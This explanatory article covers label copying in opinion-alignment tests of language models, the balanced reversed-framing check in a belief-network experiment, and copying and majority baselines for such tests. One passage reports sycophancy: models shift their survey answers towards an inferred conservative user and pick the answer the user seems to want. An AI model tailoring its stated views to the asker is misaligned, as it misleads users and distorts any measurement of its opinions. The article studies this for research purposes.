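# Label copying in tests of language models' opinion alignment, and balanced reversed framings as a control

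## What opinion-alignment tests measure and how a stated label enters the prompt

An opinion-alignment test measures how closely the opinions that a large language model states match those of a given person or group. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. In these tests, which come out of survey research, a researcher puts a survey question to the model and compares its answer with what people answered. Sometimes the researcher first tells the model one of a person's opinions and then asks for that person's view on another matter. Because related opinions often go with the same answer, a model can get the second one right by label copying, which means repeating the answer from the first, such as "probably true", whatever the two statements mean. One way to control for this is to state the person's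 opinion in two opposite wordings, so that both answers appear in the prompt (the text given to the model) and neither has an advantage.

The tests matter more in practice now that models stand in for survey respondents. Market-research firms sell synthetic panels, and in 2026 Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, built "digital twins" of its panel members (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026, *Necessary for What?*). Pew gave a model each member's demographic profile and earlier answers and had it fill in new questionnaires as that person. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

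### The parts of a test

An opinion-alignment test compares a model's answer to a statement or question with a human answer, both chosen from a fixed set. For the statement "Ghosts are real", a survey might offer six answers, from "certainly false" to "certainly true". The answer given to a statement is called its label, so the label is "probably true" if a respondent chooses that answer.

Answer scales vary widely. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) allows the stances no, neutral and yes on a question about funding for renewable energy. The prompts in *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (2025) use a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues, 2024) codes the six true-or-false answers as −3, −2, −1, +1, +2 and +3, with no neutral point.

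Researchers either let the model write an answer or read off the probability it assigns to each option. If a model assigns 70% to "agree" for every member of a group, averaging the probabilities gives 70% agreement, while taking the most likely answer for each member gives 100%. A similar difference in method may explain two findings that look contradictory. Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that the synthetic respondents in Pew's evaluation exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Wang and colleagues, who worked with probabilities, found that models make groups look more alike than they are. They point out that Pew drew a single answer per respondent, which can make a common attitude look nearly unanimous.

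For a test on individual people, one simple score is the mean absolute error (MAE): the average distance between the model's answers and the person's, in scale points. If a person answers three statements with +2, −1 and +3, and the model answers +2, +1 and +1, the errors are 0, 2 and 2, and the MAE is 4/3, or about 1.33. Lower is better. (The step from −1 to +1 counts as two points here, although "lean false" and "lean true" are neighbours, because the scale skips zero.)

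### OpinionQA: default opinions and imitation

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew surveys conducted between 2017 and 2021. Much later work builds on it. The paper compared the answers of nine models with those of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. One question asks whether a decline in membership of organised religion is good or bad for society, with five answers from "very good" to "very bad". The models, from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, are long obsolete, but researchers still use the paper's distinction between asking a model for its own default answer and asking it to answer as somebody else.

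In the default setting the prompt held the question and its options and nothing more. Santurkar and colleagues read off the probability of each option and compared this distribution with the human one. They wanted a score that respects the order of the answers. If every person says "a great deal", a model that says "a fair amount" is closer than one that says "not at all", and a plain count of matches would treat the two alike. So they numbered the options and used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of probability, multiplied by the number of steps it has to move, that turns one distribution into the other. With W for this distance and N for the number of options:

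alignment = average over all questions of 1 − W / (N − 1)

If everyone answers "a great deal" to a four-point question, a model that answers "a fair amount" is one step off and scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A model that answers "not at all" is three steps off and scores 0. When there is one person and one model answer, W is the number of steps between the two answers, so the score carries the same information as the absolute error, except that higher is better.

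By default, all nine models were further from the overall public's opinions than any of the 60 groups was. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

For the imitation setting, the team identified a group in the prompt in one of three ways: as the answer to an earlier multiple-choice question, as a free-text answer to a biographical question, or as an instruction to pretend to be, say, a Democrat. They tested 22 groups on 500 contentious questions and, for each question, counted whichever form worked best. Even with this generous scoring, most models moved only somewhat closer to the group they were imitating. The gains were similar across groups, so the groups a model had matched badly before were still the ones it matched badly.

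A low score means different things in the two settings. Democrats and Republicans disagree about guns, so a model's default answers can't match both groups. A low default score for one group may therefore show only that the model's answers are closer to the other's. A model asked to imitate each group in turn can in principle match both, so a low score in that setting means the model failed at the task.

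Later tests have often replaced the group with a single person. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* defines the individual version as learning the stance of one respondent or one political party on a given policy question. This is harder than matching a group average, and it gives researchers a reason to put more about the person into the prompt.

### What a prompt may contain about people

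Suppose a prompt contains three sentences: "You are a 23-year-old man with some college education. You believe it is probably true that ghosts are real. Personally, I think ghost stories are nonsense." The first gives demographic facts about the person the model should imitate. The second is a stated opinion, which is a statement ("ghosts are real") with its label ("probably true"), presented as that person's view. The third is the opinion of the user, the person typing, and the model should ignore it when imitating the person described.

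Prompt templates for individual tests usually separate demographic facts from stated opinions. The template in *PrimeX* (2025), a dataset of people's opinions and their reasons for them, has a slot for demographic information, then a numbered list of earlier questions with the person's answers, then the new question. Researchers can leave either slot empty to measure what the other contributes. Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* with 5,775 users of a debating website. They asked nine models of modest size to predict each user's newer stances from demographics, older stances, both or neither. The models' average macro F1, which gives the "agree" and "disagree" classes equal weight, was 50.5% with neither, close to chance. It rose to 56.0% with demographics, 56.5% with older stances and 57.8% with both.

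Those are small gains, and the two kinds of information overlap. Wang and colleagues found the same overlap in two US surveys. When models already had eight of a respondent's earlier answers, adding 15 demographic fields reduced the median model's error on individual answers by 3% in one survey and 1% in the other. In prompts of this kind, the profile adds little to the earlier answers, and how a model uses those answers matters a good deal.

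Simulated answers can also depend too heavily on a stated demographic fact, which Wang and colleagues call label-following. Here "label" means a demographic category, such as an income bracket, not an answer word. They gave each simulated respondent a stranger's profile but kept the respondent's own earlier answers. Among real people, those with household incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks or funds outside a retirement account than those earning $30,000 to $50,000. In the median model, the gap was 51 points between respondents shown those two profiles, and 2 points between respondents who actually had those incomes. Without the swap, the output would have looked like a good match to the survey, so finding the source of the match required changing the prompt. Label copying calls for the same kind of check.

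The user's opinion raises a different problem, because models tend to adjust their answers to the person asking, a habit that researchers call sycophancy. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) told six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, only that the user was a conservative Republican, without stating a view on the question. On 500 strongly partisan survey questions, the share on which a model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. Leaving out the user's description does not fully solve this. When Törnberg and Schimmel used the bare prompt and asked which answer the user wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time. A "default" opinion in the OpinionQA sense may therefore already be partly adjusted to an imagined pollster.

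Sycophancy and label copying can look alike, since both produce answers that match something in the prompt. A sycophantic answer follows the content of the user's view, while label copying repeats the label the user gave. For example, if the user says it is false that taxes are too low, and the question is whether taxes are too high, a sycophantic model answers "true" and a model that copies the label answers "false".

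### When repeating the label gives the right answer

Label copying is possible because models pick up patterns from the text in the prompt. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing applied to models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe in-context learning as adapting to a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. Given "cat: chat, dog: chien, bird:", a model continues with "oiseau" without being told to translate into French. A stated opinion also works as an example. The model may infer from it that this person believes in the supernatural, which is the inference the test is meant to measure, or only that answers in this prompt read "probably true".

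Suppose a person rates both "Ghosts are real" and "Some people can talk to the dead" as probably true. The researcher gives the model the person's rating of the first statement, then asks about the second, which is called the query. A model that connects the two beliefs answers "probably true", but so does a model that repeats the label in the prompt, and both have an error of zero.

Malone and colleagues print a sample prompt that lists four of a user's earlier stances, two labeled "agree" and two "disagree", followed by the question of whether one needs a God to explain the creation of the universe. The model predicts that the user will disagree, and gives as its reason that the user has already disagreed with claims about God. It may well have reached the prediction that way, but copying the "disagree" label from the stance closest in subject, on whether humans are God's main focus, would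 have produced the same prediction.

Whether copying a stated label improves a model's accuracy depends on keying, which is the end of the measured opinion that a "true" or "agree" answer counts towards. "Ghosts are real" and "Some people can talk to the dead" have the same keying, since "true" counts towards belief in the supernatural in both. "No one can talk to the dead" has the opposite keying. If all of a questionnaire's statements on a topic have the same keying, people with consistent views will give most of them the same label, and a model that copies will be right most of the time. Copying doesn't help in this way in OpinionQA's multiple-choice form of imitation, because the letter that stands for "Democrat" in a question about party is unrelated to the letter of the right answer in a question about guns.

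A model can also favour a label without copying it. Response bias is a tendency towards certain labels or positions regardless of content, such as picking whichever option comes first. Acquiescence is response bias towards agreeing, as when a respondent agrees both that taxes are too high and that they are too low. An acquiescent model answers "agree" even when the prompt states no opinion. Label copying occurs only when the prompt contains a label, and it yields "disagree" just as readily. Santurkar and colleagues checked for position bias by shuffling the options, which lowered alignment scores slightly for all models but left their ranking unchanged. Shuffling does not prevent label copying, because the words "probably true" remain in the prompt whatever the order of the options.

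A reversed framing exposes label copying by rewording the person's opinion so that it takes the opposite label. The researcher now tells the model that the person thinks it "probably false" that ghosts are not real. To the query about talking to the dead, a model that uses the meaning still answers "probably true", while a model that copies the label answers "probably false", four points away from the person's own answer on the scale from −3 to +3. An acquiescent model would also answer "probably true", but only because it tends to agree with statements, so detecting acquiescence requires reversing the query as well.

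## The belief-network experiment and its balanced reversed statements

Chuang and colleagues used reversed framings in an experiment on whether a single stated opinion is enough to make a model answer like a particular person. They started from the observation that people's opinions are often related. For example, people who want the government to support welfare programmes are also more likely to favour higher taxes on the rich and strong protection for unions. A set of related opinions and the links between them is called a belief network. Language models may have learned these links from human writing. If they have, stating one opinion in the prompt should also shift the model's related opinions to match.

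Chuang and colleagues released two versions of the experiment. The first, posted in June 2024, covers two models and 18 statements and gives a result for each statement. The second, published that November, covers four models and nine groups of statements, but gives the results of the balanced check only as averages. The four models are GPT-3.5 Turbo (ChatGPT in the paper), GPT-4o mini, Mistral 7B and LLaMA 3.1. Far stronger models have since replaced them, so the results are now mainly of interest for the method.

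### The survey and its nine groups of statements

The human answers came from 564 people in the United States who took a survey on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2018. Vincent Frigo, one of the paper's authors, had developed the survey in earlier work. Respondents used the six-point scale without a midpoint to rate 64 statements on subjects ranging from history and health to conspiracy theories.

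The team used factor analysis to find the bundles. This method uses the correlations between every pair of statements to identify a small number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that account for most of the pattern. A statement's loading on a factor measures how strongly the two are connected. Nine factors accounted for 72% of the variance, and the researchers named them Ghost, Psychics, Religion, Trump, Partisan, Economic, LowInfo, Health and Conspiracy. They grouped each statement under the factor on which it loaded most strongly.

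In each group, the statement with the highest loading was the stated opinion, and the others were the queries. The Ghost group's stated opinion was about conversing with the dead, and the Partisan group's was about gun control laws and gun deaths.

Label copying works well on this survey because of how the statements are worded. Frigo phrased them so that "true" is the factual or consensus answer. In the Ghost group, this makes every statement a denial, such as that no one is able to converse with the dead or that no alien spacecraft has ever crashed near Roswell. The whole group is therefore keyed the same way, with "true" always expressing disbelief.

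### Prompts and conditions

The researchers described the person in the system message, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The message opened with "You are role playing a real person" and then listed nine facts, including age, race, income, home state and political leaning. The stated opinion followed the pattern "You believe that [statement] is Probably True." The user's message then gave the query and six answer options. Each option repeated the query statement and ended in a label, the same form as the stated opinion, so a model could copy just by choosing the option with the same label.

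The team varied how much of this information the prompt contained. The table gives ChatGPT's mean absolute error at three temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and the main experiments used a temperature of 0.7.

| Information in the prompt | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 1.80 | 1.68 | 1.66 |
| Demographics | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.71 |
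| Demographics and an unrelated stated opinion | 1.66 | 1.67 | 1.68 |
| A related stated opinion, no demographics | 1.43 | 1.48 | 1.49 |
| Demographics and a related stated opinion | 1.37 | 1.34 | 1.44 |
| Demographics, a related stated opinion and the person's answer to the query | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

At the main setting, demographics alone did not reduce ChatGPT's error, which was 1.70 with them and 1.68 without. Adding an opinion from the same group as the query reduced the error to 1.34, while adding one from another group left it at 1.67. The authors treat the last row as the upper bound on alignment, since the prompt there already contains the right answer. The related opinion closed 28% of the gap between demographics alone and that bound (0.36 of 1.28 points). The gains were largest in the Ghost and Psychics groups.

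The paper gives the possible range of the error as 0 to 4, which would fit a five-point scale, but the largest possible error on a scale from −3 to +3 is 6. It is therefore unclear whether an error of 1.34 means 1.34 points on the scale as published. Comparisons between conditions still hold if the team coded all of them in the same way.

The June version also reports Kendall's tau, a rank correlation between −1 and 1. Tau is high when the model rates a statement as truer for the people who rated it as truer themselves, regardless of the overall level of the answers. By this measure, demographics were nearly useless for the Ghost statements. Given demographics alone, Mistral answered each Ghost statement identically for all 564 people, so tau is undefined. When the models were also given the related opinion, tau for the statement about seeing ghosts was 0.53 for ChatGPT and 0.59 for Mistral.

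### Why the unrelated opinion is not a test for copying

A model that only copied labels would also produce the contrast between 1.34 and 1.67, so the contrast does not show that the models used the meaning of the stated opinion. The paper presents it as support for the view that an opinion affects only its neighbours in the belief network.

Suppose two people answer +2 to both of two ghost statements and two others answer −2 to both. In each pair, one person answers +2 on gun control and the other answers −2. A model that copies each person's label from one ghost statement to the other is always right, so its average error is 0. If it copies the gun-control label instead, it is right for one person in each pair and four points off for the other, so its average error is 2. A model that ignores the person and always answers +2 also has an average error of 2. Compared with that model, a pure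 copier reduces the error from 2 to 0 when given the related opinion and doesn't reduce it when given the unrelated one. The copier doesn't need to know how ghosts and guns are related, because the pattern is already in the human answers.

The same objection applies to another result in the June version. Across the queries, tau correlated at 0.77 with a statement's loading on its factor, which the June version presents as a sign that alignment follows the structure of the belief network. However, a person also tends to give the same label to two statements that load heavily on the same factor, so copying works best where the loadings are high.

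The unrelated opinion raised LLaMA 3.1's error from 1.91 to 2.16. Copying could have this effect. A model that gives everyone the same moderate answer makes moderate errors, and replacing those answers with labels from an unrelated subject scatters them, which could increase the error. But irrelevant material can also mislead models in other ways. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Opinions* reports that a single irrelevant detail about a person can skew a model's predictions by up to 30%. Counting how often LLaMA 3.1 repeated the unrelated label would help distinguish the two explanations.

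### The balanced check

The authors note that a model could appear aligned by merely repeating the label of the stated opinion, because that opinion correlates by definition with the others in its group. They therefore reran the related-opinion condition with every stated opinion framed in two ways. In their example, the person finds it certainly true that states with strict gun laws have fewer gun deaths per head, and certainly false that they have more. (These are not strict opposites, since the number of deaths could also be equal.) They put both sentences in the prompt in random order, so neither label was more frequent or regularly came last before the query.

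ChatGPT's average error rose from 1.34 to 1.41, still well below the 1.70 with demographics alone. One way to express this is the share of the improvement over demographics that survives balancing:

surviving share = (demographics error − balanced error) / (demographics error − original error)

For ChatGPT this is (1.70 − 1.41) / (1.70 − 1.34) = 0.29 / 0.36, or about 81%. The same calculation gives about 71% for GPT-4o mini, 91% for Mistral and 65% for LLaMA 3.1. The paper does not report these percentages. They are calculated here from the rounded averages in its tables, and rounding alone means the ChatGPT figure could be anywhere from 78% to 83%.

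Sampling error is a bigger problem, and the paper gives no uncertainty intervals for the balanced results. The temperature table gives a rough idea of how large this error might be. ChatGPT's error with a related opinion varies between 1.34 and 1.44 depending on the temperature, and the 0.07 points it lost through balancing are smaller than that 0.10-point range. The surviving shares are therefore a poor basis for ranking the four models.

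The averages also hide differences between subjects. The June version has the errors for two groups and two models:

| Model and group | Demographics | Related opinion, original framing | Related opinion, both framings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Ghost | 2.54 | 1.29 | 1.64 |
| ChatGPT, Partisan | 1.32 | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| Mistral, Ghost | 1.82 | 1.28 | 1.26 |
| Mistral, Partisan | 1.32 | 1.28 | 1.23 |

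ChatGPT kept 72% of its improvement on the Ghost statements, and Mistral kept all of it. There was hardly any improvement on the Partisan statements to begin with, so the share kept there means little.

The authors write that balancing preserves the advantage of a related opinion over demographics. The errors in the table support this, but the rank correlations for the Partisan group are less favourable. On whether the global climate is rapidly growing warmer, ChatGPT's tau was 0.27 with demographics alone, 0.27 with the gun-control opinion added, and 0.03 once that opinion appeared in both framings. Mistral's went from 0.32 to 0.38 and then to 0.14. Both models also ended up below their demographics-only level on whether human activity causes the warming. On these two statements, the balanced prompt left the models worse at telling believers from doubters than demographics alone did.

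The two measures can disagree because error can fall even if the model gets no better at telling individuals apart. If most people lean towards "true" and a model switches from "certainly false" to "lean true" for everybody, its error drops sharply. This may account for part of the improvement that remains after balancing, at least on political subjects. The evidence for a real effect is better on the Ghost statements, where ChatGPT's average tau rose from 0.03 with demographics to 0.31 with the related opinion, and fell only to 0.24 after balancing. Mistral's stayed at 0.32 on the ten queries where it is defined.

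### Copying or a harder prompt

Copying may not account for all of the 19% of ChatGPT's improvement that was lost under the balanced prompt, because that prompt differs from the original in more than its labels. It is longer, it contains a sentence that the person rejects, and the model has to work out that rejecting "more deaths" amounts to accepting "fewer deaths". These differences could lower the accuracy even of a model that never copied labels.

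Asking the models about the stated opinion itself gives some evidence on this point. In the June version, ChatGPT's tau for the gun-control statement fell from 0.98 to 0.88 when the prompt held both framings, so the second sentence caused some confusion even about an opinion stated in the prompt. For the statement about the dead, tau stayed near 1 (0.98 and 0.99), yet ChatGPT's error rose most in this group. This simple kind of confusion therefore can't account for the whole loss. It may still be harder to draw an inference from two opposed sentences than to look one of them up.

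The size of the loss is also a poor guide to the amount of copying. If a person answers +3 to the stated opinion and +2 to the query, copying the original label gives an error of one point and copying the reversed label gives an error of five. A model that picks between them at random is off by three points on average, two more than before balancing. If every copied answer behaved like this, copying in only 3.5% of ChatGPT's answers would produce its loss of 0.07 points. If the model instead gave its demographics-only answers, which have an error of 1.70, whenever the labels conflicted, each copied answer would get worse by 0.7 points, and 10% of all answers would have to be copies. Both figures depend on the example, but they show that the copied share could be far from 19%.

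A further condition, in which the second sentence rewords the first but keeps its label, could have separated the two explanations better. For instance, the second sentence could say that it is certainly true that states with looser gun laws have more gun deaths. This prompt would be about as long as the balanced one and would also require the model to connect two wordings, but both labels would agree. If the error rose just as much, the opposed labels would not be the cause.

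*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) provides independent evidence that an answer word can influence answers to other questions. Armstrong fixed a model's first answer about a subject as "yes" or "no" and measured how this changed its answer to a different question about the same subject, such as whether chess is a sport and then whether it is physically demanding. In all 22 models he tested, most of the effect ran through a single direction in the model's internal activity, which was the same for activities, foods, animals and social groups. When he removed that direction, at most 17% of the effect remained. So models have a general mechanism by which an earlier "yes" influences later answers, but it isn't plain copying, because for some pairs of questions a "yes" made the next "yes" less likely. Armstrong also studied answers in the model's own earlier turn, whereas the belief-network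 experiment put the opinions in the model's instructions.

The remaining improvement is also open to doubt. All the queries kept their original wording, so the check cannot detect a general leaning towards "true", and a model could still copy the label of whichever stated sentence is worded most like the query. The paper also lacks a copying baseline, meaning the error of a simple rule that answers every query with the person's stated label. Without it, readers cannot tell whether the models' error of 1.34 was better than copying would achieve. Training ChatGPT on the opinions instead of stating them in the prompt (after evening out the labels in the training data) gave a smaller gain in the same direction, but the balanced check covered only the prompts.

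### Later tests of the same ideas

No one seems to have directly replicated the experiment with newer models, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to parts of it. Demographics still predict people's opinions poorly. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the demographics and personality traits of 341 people and asked for each person's view of statements about immigration or about oil and fuel. The highest correlation between a model's answers and the people's was 0.31.

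Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, got a similar result with more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They had 391 people in Britain rate their agreement with a proposal, read three comments about it and rate it again. The models could not reproduce the first rating from a personal profile. When the prompt contained that first rating, their predictions of the second were off by 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. This resembles the gain from a stated opinion, and copying could again explain it, since people often kept their first rating. Half of the participants saw a negated version of each proposal, but this does not control for copying, because the negation varied between people and not within a prompt. However, the models did not simply repeat the first rating, since they changed ratings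 more often than the people did.

The study most similar to the belief-network test is by Malone and colleagues, who found that earlier stances helped models predict later ones. They removed any earlier stance whose text was too similar to the query, so that a model could not get the answer from a near-duplicate. This guards against repeated content, but a model could still copy "agree" from a quite different statement. Their results for politics match those for the Partisan group. The average score was 57.5% with demographics and 56.8% with earlier stances, so the stances offered no advantage over demographics.

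Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, supplied something close to the missing baseline. They hid part of people's answers in two surveys and had three 2026 models predict them. For comparison, they used a program that writes out every possible answer as a sentence and picks the one most similar in text to an answer the person has already given, using no other information about the person. In a survey on automated vehicles, all three models beat the program. In a survey on light electric vehicles, whose data are not public, none of the models did clearly better than the program when only 20% of a person's answers were known. When half were known, two of the three did better. A good score from a few stated opinions may therefore reflect little more than similarity between sentences.

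A language model simulating survey respondents can repeat their old answers when the prompt already contains the same question. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to predict people's answers to a 2026 survey from their 2025 answers. The model generally did much better than a rule that borrows the results of the most similar old question, with a rank correlation with the real average answers of 0.71, against 0.22 for the rule. But one question, about whether the windows had been open in the past 24 hours, had also been in the 2025 survey, and every simulated respondent repeated its old answer to it. The predicted average therefore stayed at 0.36, while the real average rose to 0.62.

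## Estimating the score a model would get by copying labels

The windows question is easy to judge because the prompt included the same question. When the stated opinion and the query are different statements, a researcher needs to know how strongly models tend to repeat labels and what score a rule that only repeated labels would get. The researcher can calculate that score from human answers alone, before running a model.

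### Why models repeat labels

Research on label copying began with few-shot prompts, which show a model a few solved examples of a task and then an unsolved one. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that OpenAI's GPT-3 favoured the label that occurred most often among the examples (majority-label bias), labels near the end of the prompt (recency bias), and words that were frequent in its training text (common-token bias).

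In one test, a small version of GPT-3 sorted film reviews into positive and negative. After three positive examples and then a negative one, it answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time. On a task with 14 categories, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, and Zhao and colleagues attributed such drops to the model repeating the example's category. A prompt that states one opinion has much the same form as a prompt with one example.

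The paper also contains an early version of a copying baseline. On factual questions, with four answered questions in the prompt, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of those four answers. Repeating one of them would have been correct 24.7% of the time, so only repetition beyond that rate suggests copying.

In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) sort label biases by source. Vanilla-label bias is a preference for a label whatever the prompt contains, such as "probably true" over the rarer "lean true". Context-label bias comes from the examples in the prompt and includes majority-label and recency bias. Domain-label bias comes from the vocabulary of the subject. When Fei and colleagues gave the open model GPT-J random words from a collection of tweets used to study hate speech, it put 95% of its probability on "hate" and 5% on "neutral". Random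 English words produced no such preference.

In an opinion test, words like "ghost" and "astrology" might similarly bias a model towards "false" even when the prompt states no one's opinion. Only context-label bias can produce label copying, so a run of "false" answers is weak evidence of copying until the researcher has also tested the prompt without a stated opinion.

Later models still follow the labels in their prompts. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet medical images with diagnoses, then new images to diagnose. The models' share of positive diagnoses rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples. (The chest X-ray results exclude Claude, which declined to answer too often.) In most comparisons, the models also picked up different rates for different groups of patients within one prompt. On skin images, the gap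 between predictions for light and dark skin reached about 30 percentage points when malignancy was more common in one group's examples.

This may be reasonable. If most of the examples are malignant, the next case may well be too, and someone who has agreed with nine statements out of ten will probably agree with the eleventh. Label frequencies give information about a person, including how readily they say "agree" to any statement. But a model can use this information without relating one opinion to another, which is a problem for an opinion test.

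Models may also copy one label more readily than the other. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B decide whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable, after four examples with "yes" or "no" verdicts. With three "yes" examples and one "no", the model accepted 86.0% of the answers in one dataset, where human judges accepted 56.5%. With three "no" examples and one "yes", it accepted 58.0%, close to the human rate. A second dataset showed the same pattern. Each skew was tested with only one set of examples, and the mostly "yes" set also had a different mix of questions. But with a single example in the prompt, the model again accepted more answers after a "yes" than after a "no", by 5 and 7 points in the two datasets. This is a reason for opinion tests to count repeated labels separately for people whose stated label was "true" and people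 whose stated label was "false".

### Similar statements and their labels

Models are more likely to copy labels from some examples than from others. *Z-ICL* (2022) describes a "copying effect", in which a model tends to take the label of the example most similar to the query. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports an experiment that placed the query itself, with a label, among ten examples. The models did not always repeat that label when the query appeared once among the examples, but they always did when it appeared four times.

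Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, propose how this works inside a model. They replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar" to keep the models from relying on what they had learned about a task in training. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Disabling 12 of them, about 1% of the total, cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%.

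Under Yu and Ananiadou's hypothesis, the position of each label in the prompt also holds information about its example. The heads compare the query with each example and pass on more of a label if its example resembles the query. A frequent label gains because the heads collect it from more places, and a recent label gains because position affects the comparison. They tested the hypothesis on Llama-7B and GPT-J. The corrections they derived from it reduced majority-label bias by 22% and recency bias by 17%, so it probably leaves much unexplained.

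If the account is broadly right, copying should be strongest in belief-network tests, where the stated opinion is chosen because it is close to the query. A copying model would then also respond less to an unrelated opinion, as ChatGPT did in the experiment by Chuang and colleagues.

The account also makes copying harder to distinguish from understanding, since the model uses meaning to choose which label to copy. But it may not check whether the label still fits. For example, "No one can talk to the dead" and "Ghosts are real" are close in subject, so the model could copy the label "certainly false" from the first to the second, although a person who rejects the first probably accepts the second.

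### The copying baseline

On a numerical scale, the copying baseline (the error from always repeating the stated label) is the mean absolute difference between the two human answers:

copying error = average over all people of |stated opinion − query opinion|

Suppose five people answer the stated opinion with +3, +2, −1, −2 and +1, and the query with +2, +2, +1, −3 and +3. The differences are 1, 0, 2, 1 and 2, so the copying error is 6/5, or 1.2. Another baseline is to predict the same answer for everyone. The single answer with the lowest error is the median of the query answers, here +2, which gives an error of 7/5, or 1.4. A model with an error of 1.3 on these people would beat the constant answer but still do worse than copying.

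The calculation requires each person's answers to both statements, but published averages do not include them. The survey data from the belief-network experiment are available on request, so anyone who obtains them could calculate the missing baseline without running a model.

With two labels, the score is the share of people who give both statements the same label. A formula shows what this share depends on. Let p be the share of people who answer "agree", the same for both statements, and r the correlation between the two answers. If the answers were unrelated, a share p² would agree with both statements and (1 − p)² with neither. A correlation of r adds rp(1 − p) to each of these shares, so:

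copier's accuracy = p² + (1 − p)² + 2rp(1 − p)

If the correlation between the two opinions is a modest 0.3 and half of the people agree with each statement, the copier scores 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.15, or 65%. If 80% agree with each statement and the correlation is the same, it scores 0.64 + 0.04 + 0.096, or 77.6%. Of those 77.6 points, 68 come from the uneven labels, whatever the reason for the unevenness, and would remain even if the two opinions were unrelated.

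The two statements in a real pair rarely have the same share of agreement. If the shares are p and q, the accuracy is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) + 2r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)). With p = 0.5, q = 0.8 and the same correlation, the accuracy falls to 62%. When the data are available, counting the matching labels is simpler. The formula is more useful for planning a test, or for checking a paper that reports only shares and correlations.

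The correlation can also be negative, and usually is when two statements have opposite keying. At p = 0.5 and r = −0.3, copying scores 35%, which is worse than guessing.

When a prompt contains several stated opinions, "copying" could mean repeating the latest label, the most frequent one, or the one attached to the most similar statement. These rules can score differently, so the researcher should choose one before seeing the model's results, or report all three. The text-similarity program used by Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl is close to the third rule. In the survey on light electric vehicles, with 20% of answers known, the better version of the program scored 0.95 out of 1 for how well the completed data preserved the pattern of relationships between questions, while the three language models scored between 0.87 and 0.91. Realistic correlations between simulated answers therefore do not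 prove that a model has related the opinions by their meaning.

### The majority-answer baseline

Always giving the same answer sometimes scores higher than copying. When 80% of people agree with the query, always answering "agree" scores 80%, while copying scores 77.6%. The table compares the two rules at a correlation of 0.3.

| Share of people who agree | Accuracy of copying | Accuracy of always answering "agree" |
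|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65.0% | 50% |
| 60% | 66.4% | 60% |
| 70% | 70.6% | 70% |
| 80% | 77.6% | 80% |
| 90% | 87.4% | 90% |

For p of at least 0.5, copying scores higher only if the correlation r is greater than 1 − 1/(2p), which is 0.375 at p = 0.8.

An alignment score should therefore be reported with both baselines, calculated for the same people and statements. An accuracy of 79% would be impressive for a pair of statements on which people are evenly divided. At p = 0.8, it would be higher than the copier's score but lower than that of a respondent who uses no information about the person.

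Models sometimes default to the most common answer. In a pilot run, Chuang and colleagues trained ChatGPT on people's opinions without first balancing the labels, and it mostly gave the most common one. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) reports the majority baseline next to its results, which makes this behaviour easy to spot. In that study, models were given a Swiss politician's yes-or-no answers to 60 policy questions and asked for the politician's view on each of seven further statements. GPT-3.5 was right 88.9% of the time on whether digitalisation offers more opportunities than risks, the same score it would have got by giving every politician the majority answer. Its accuracy matched the majority baseline to one decimal place on five of the seven statements.

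Larger models scored much higher than the same baseline. Llama 3.1 405B averaged 88.8% over the seven statements, compared with 61.6% for the majority baseline. On the digitalisation statement, however, it scored 88.3%, just below the baseline. The baseline for that statement is so high that a model's score on it is almost no evidence of whether the model can tell politicians apart.

Tests that give a model only demographic facts have no stated label to copy, but they need baselines too. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared four language models with the most common answer to each question, with a lookup table of the most common answer among people with the same demographics, and with statistical models trained on demographics. They fitted these baselines to human answers kept apart from the test cases. No language model beat the strongest baseline. On questions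 about values in 63 countries, all four were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline.

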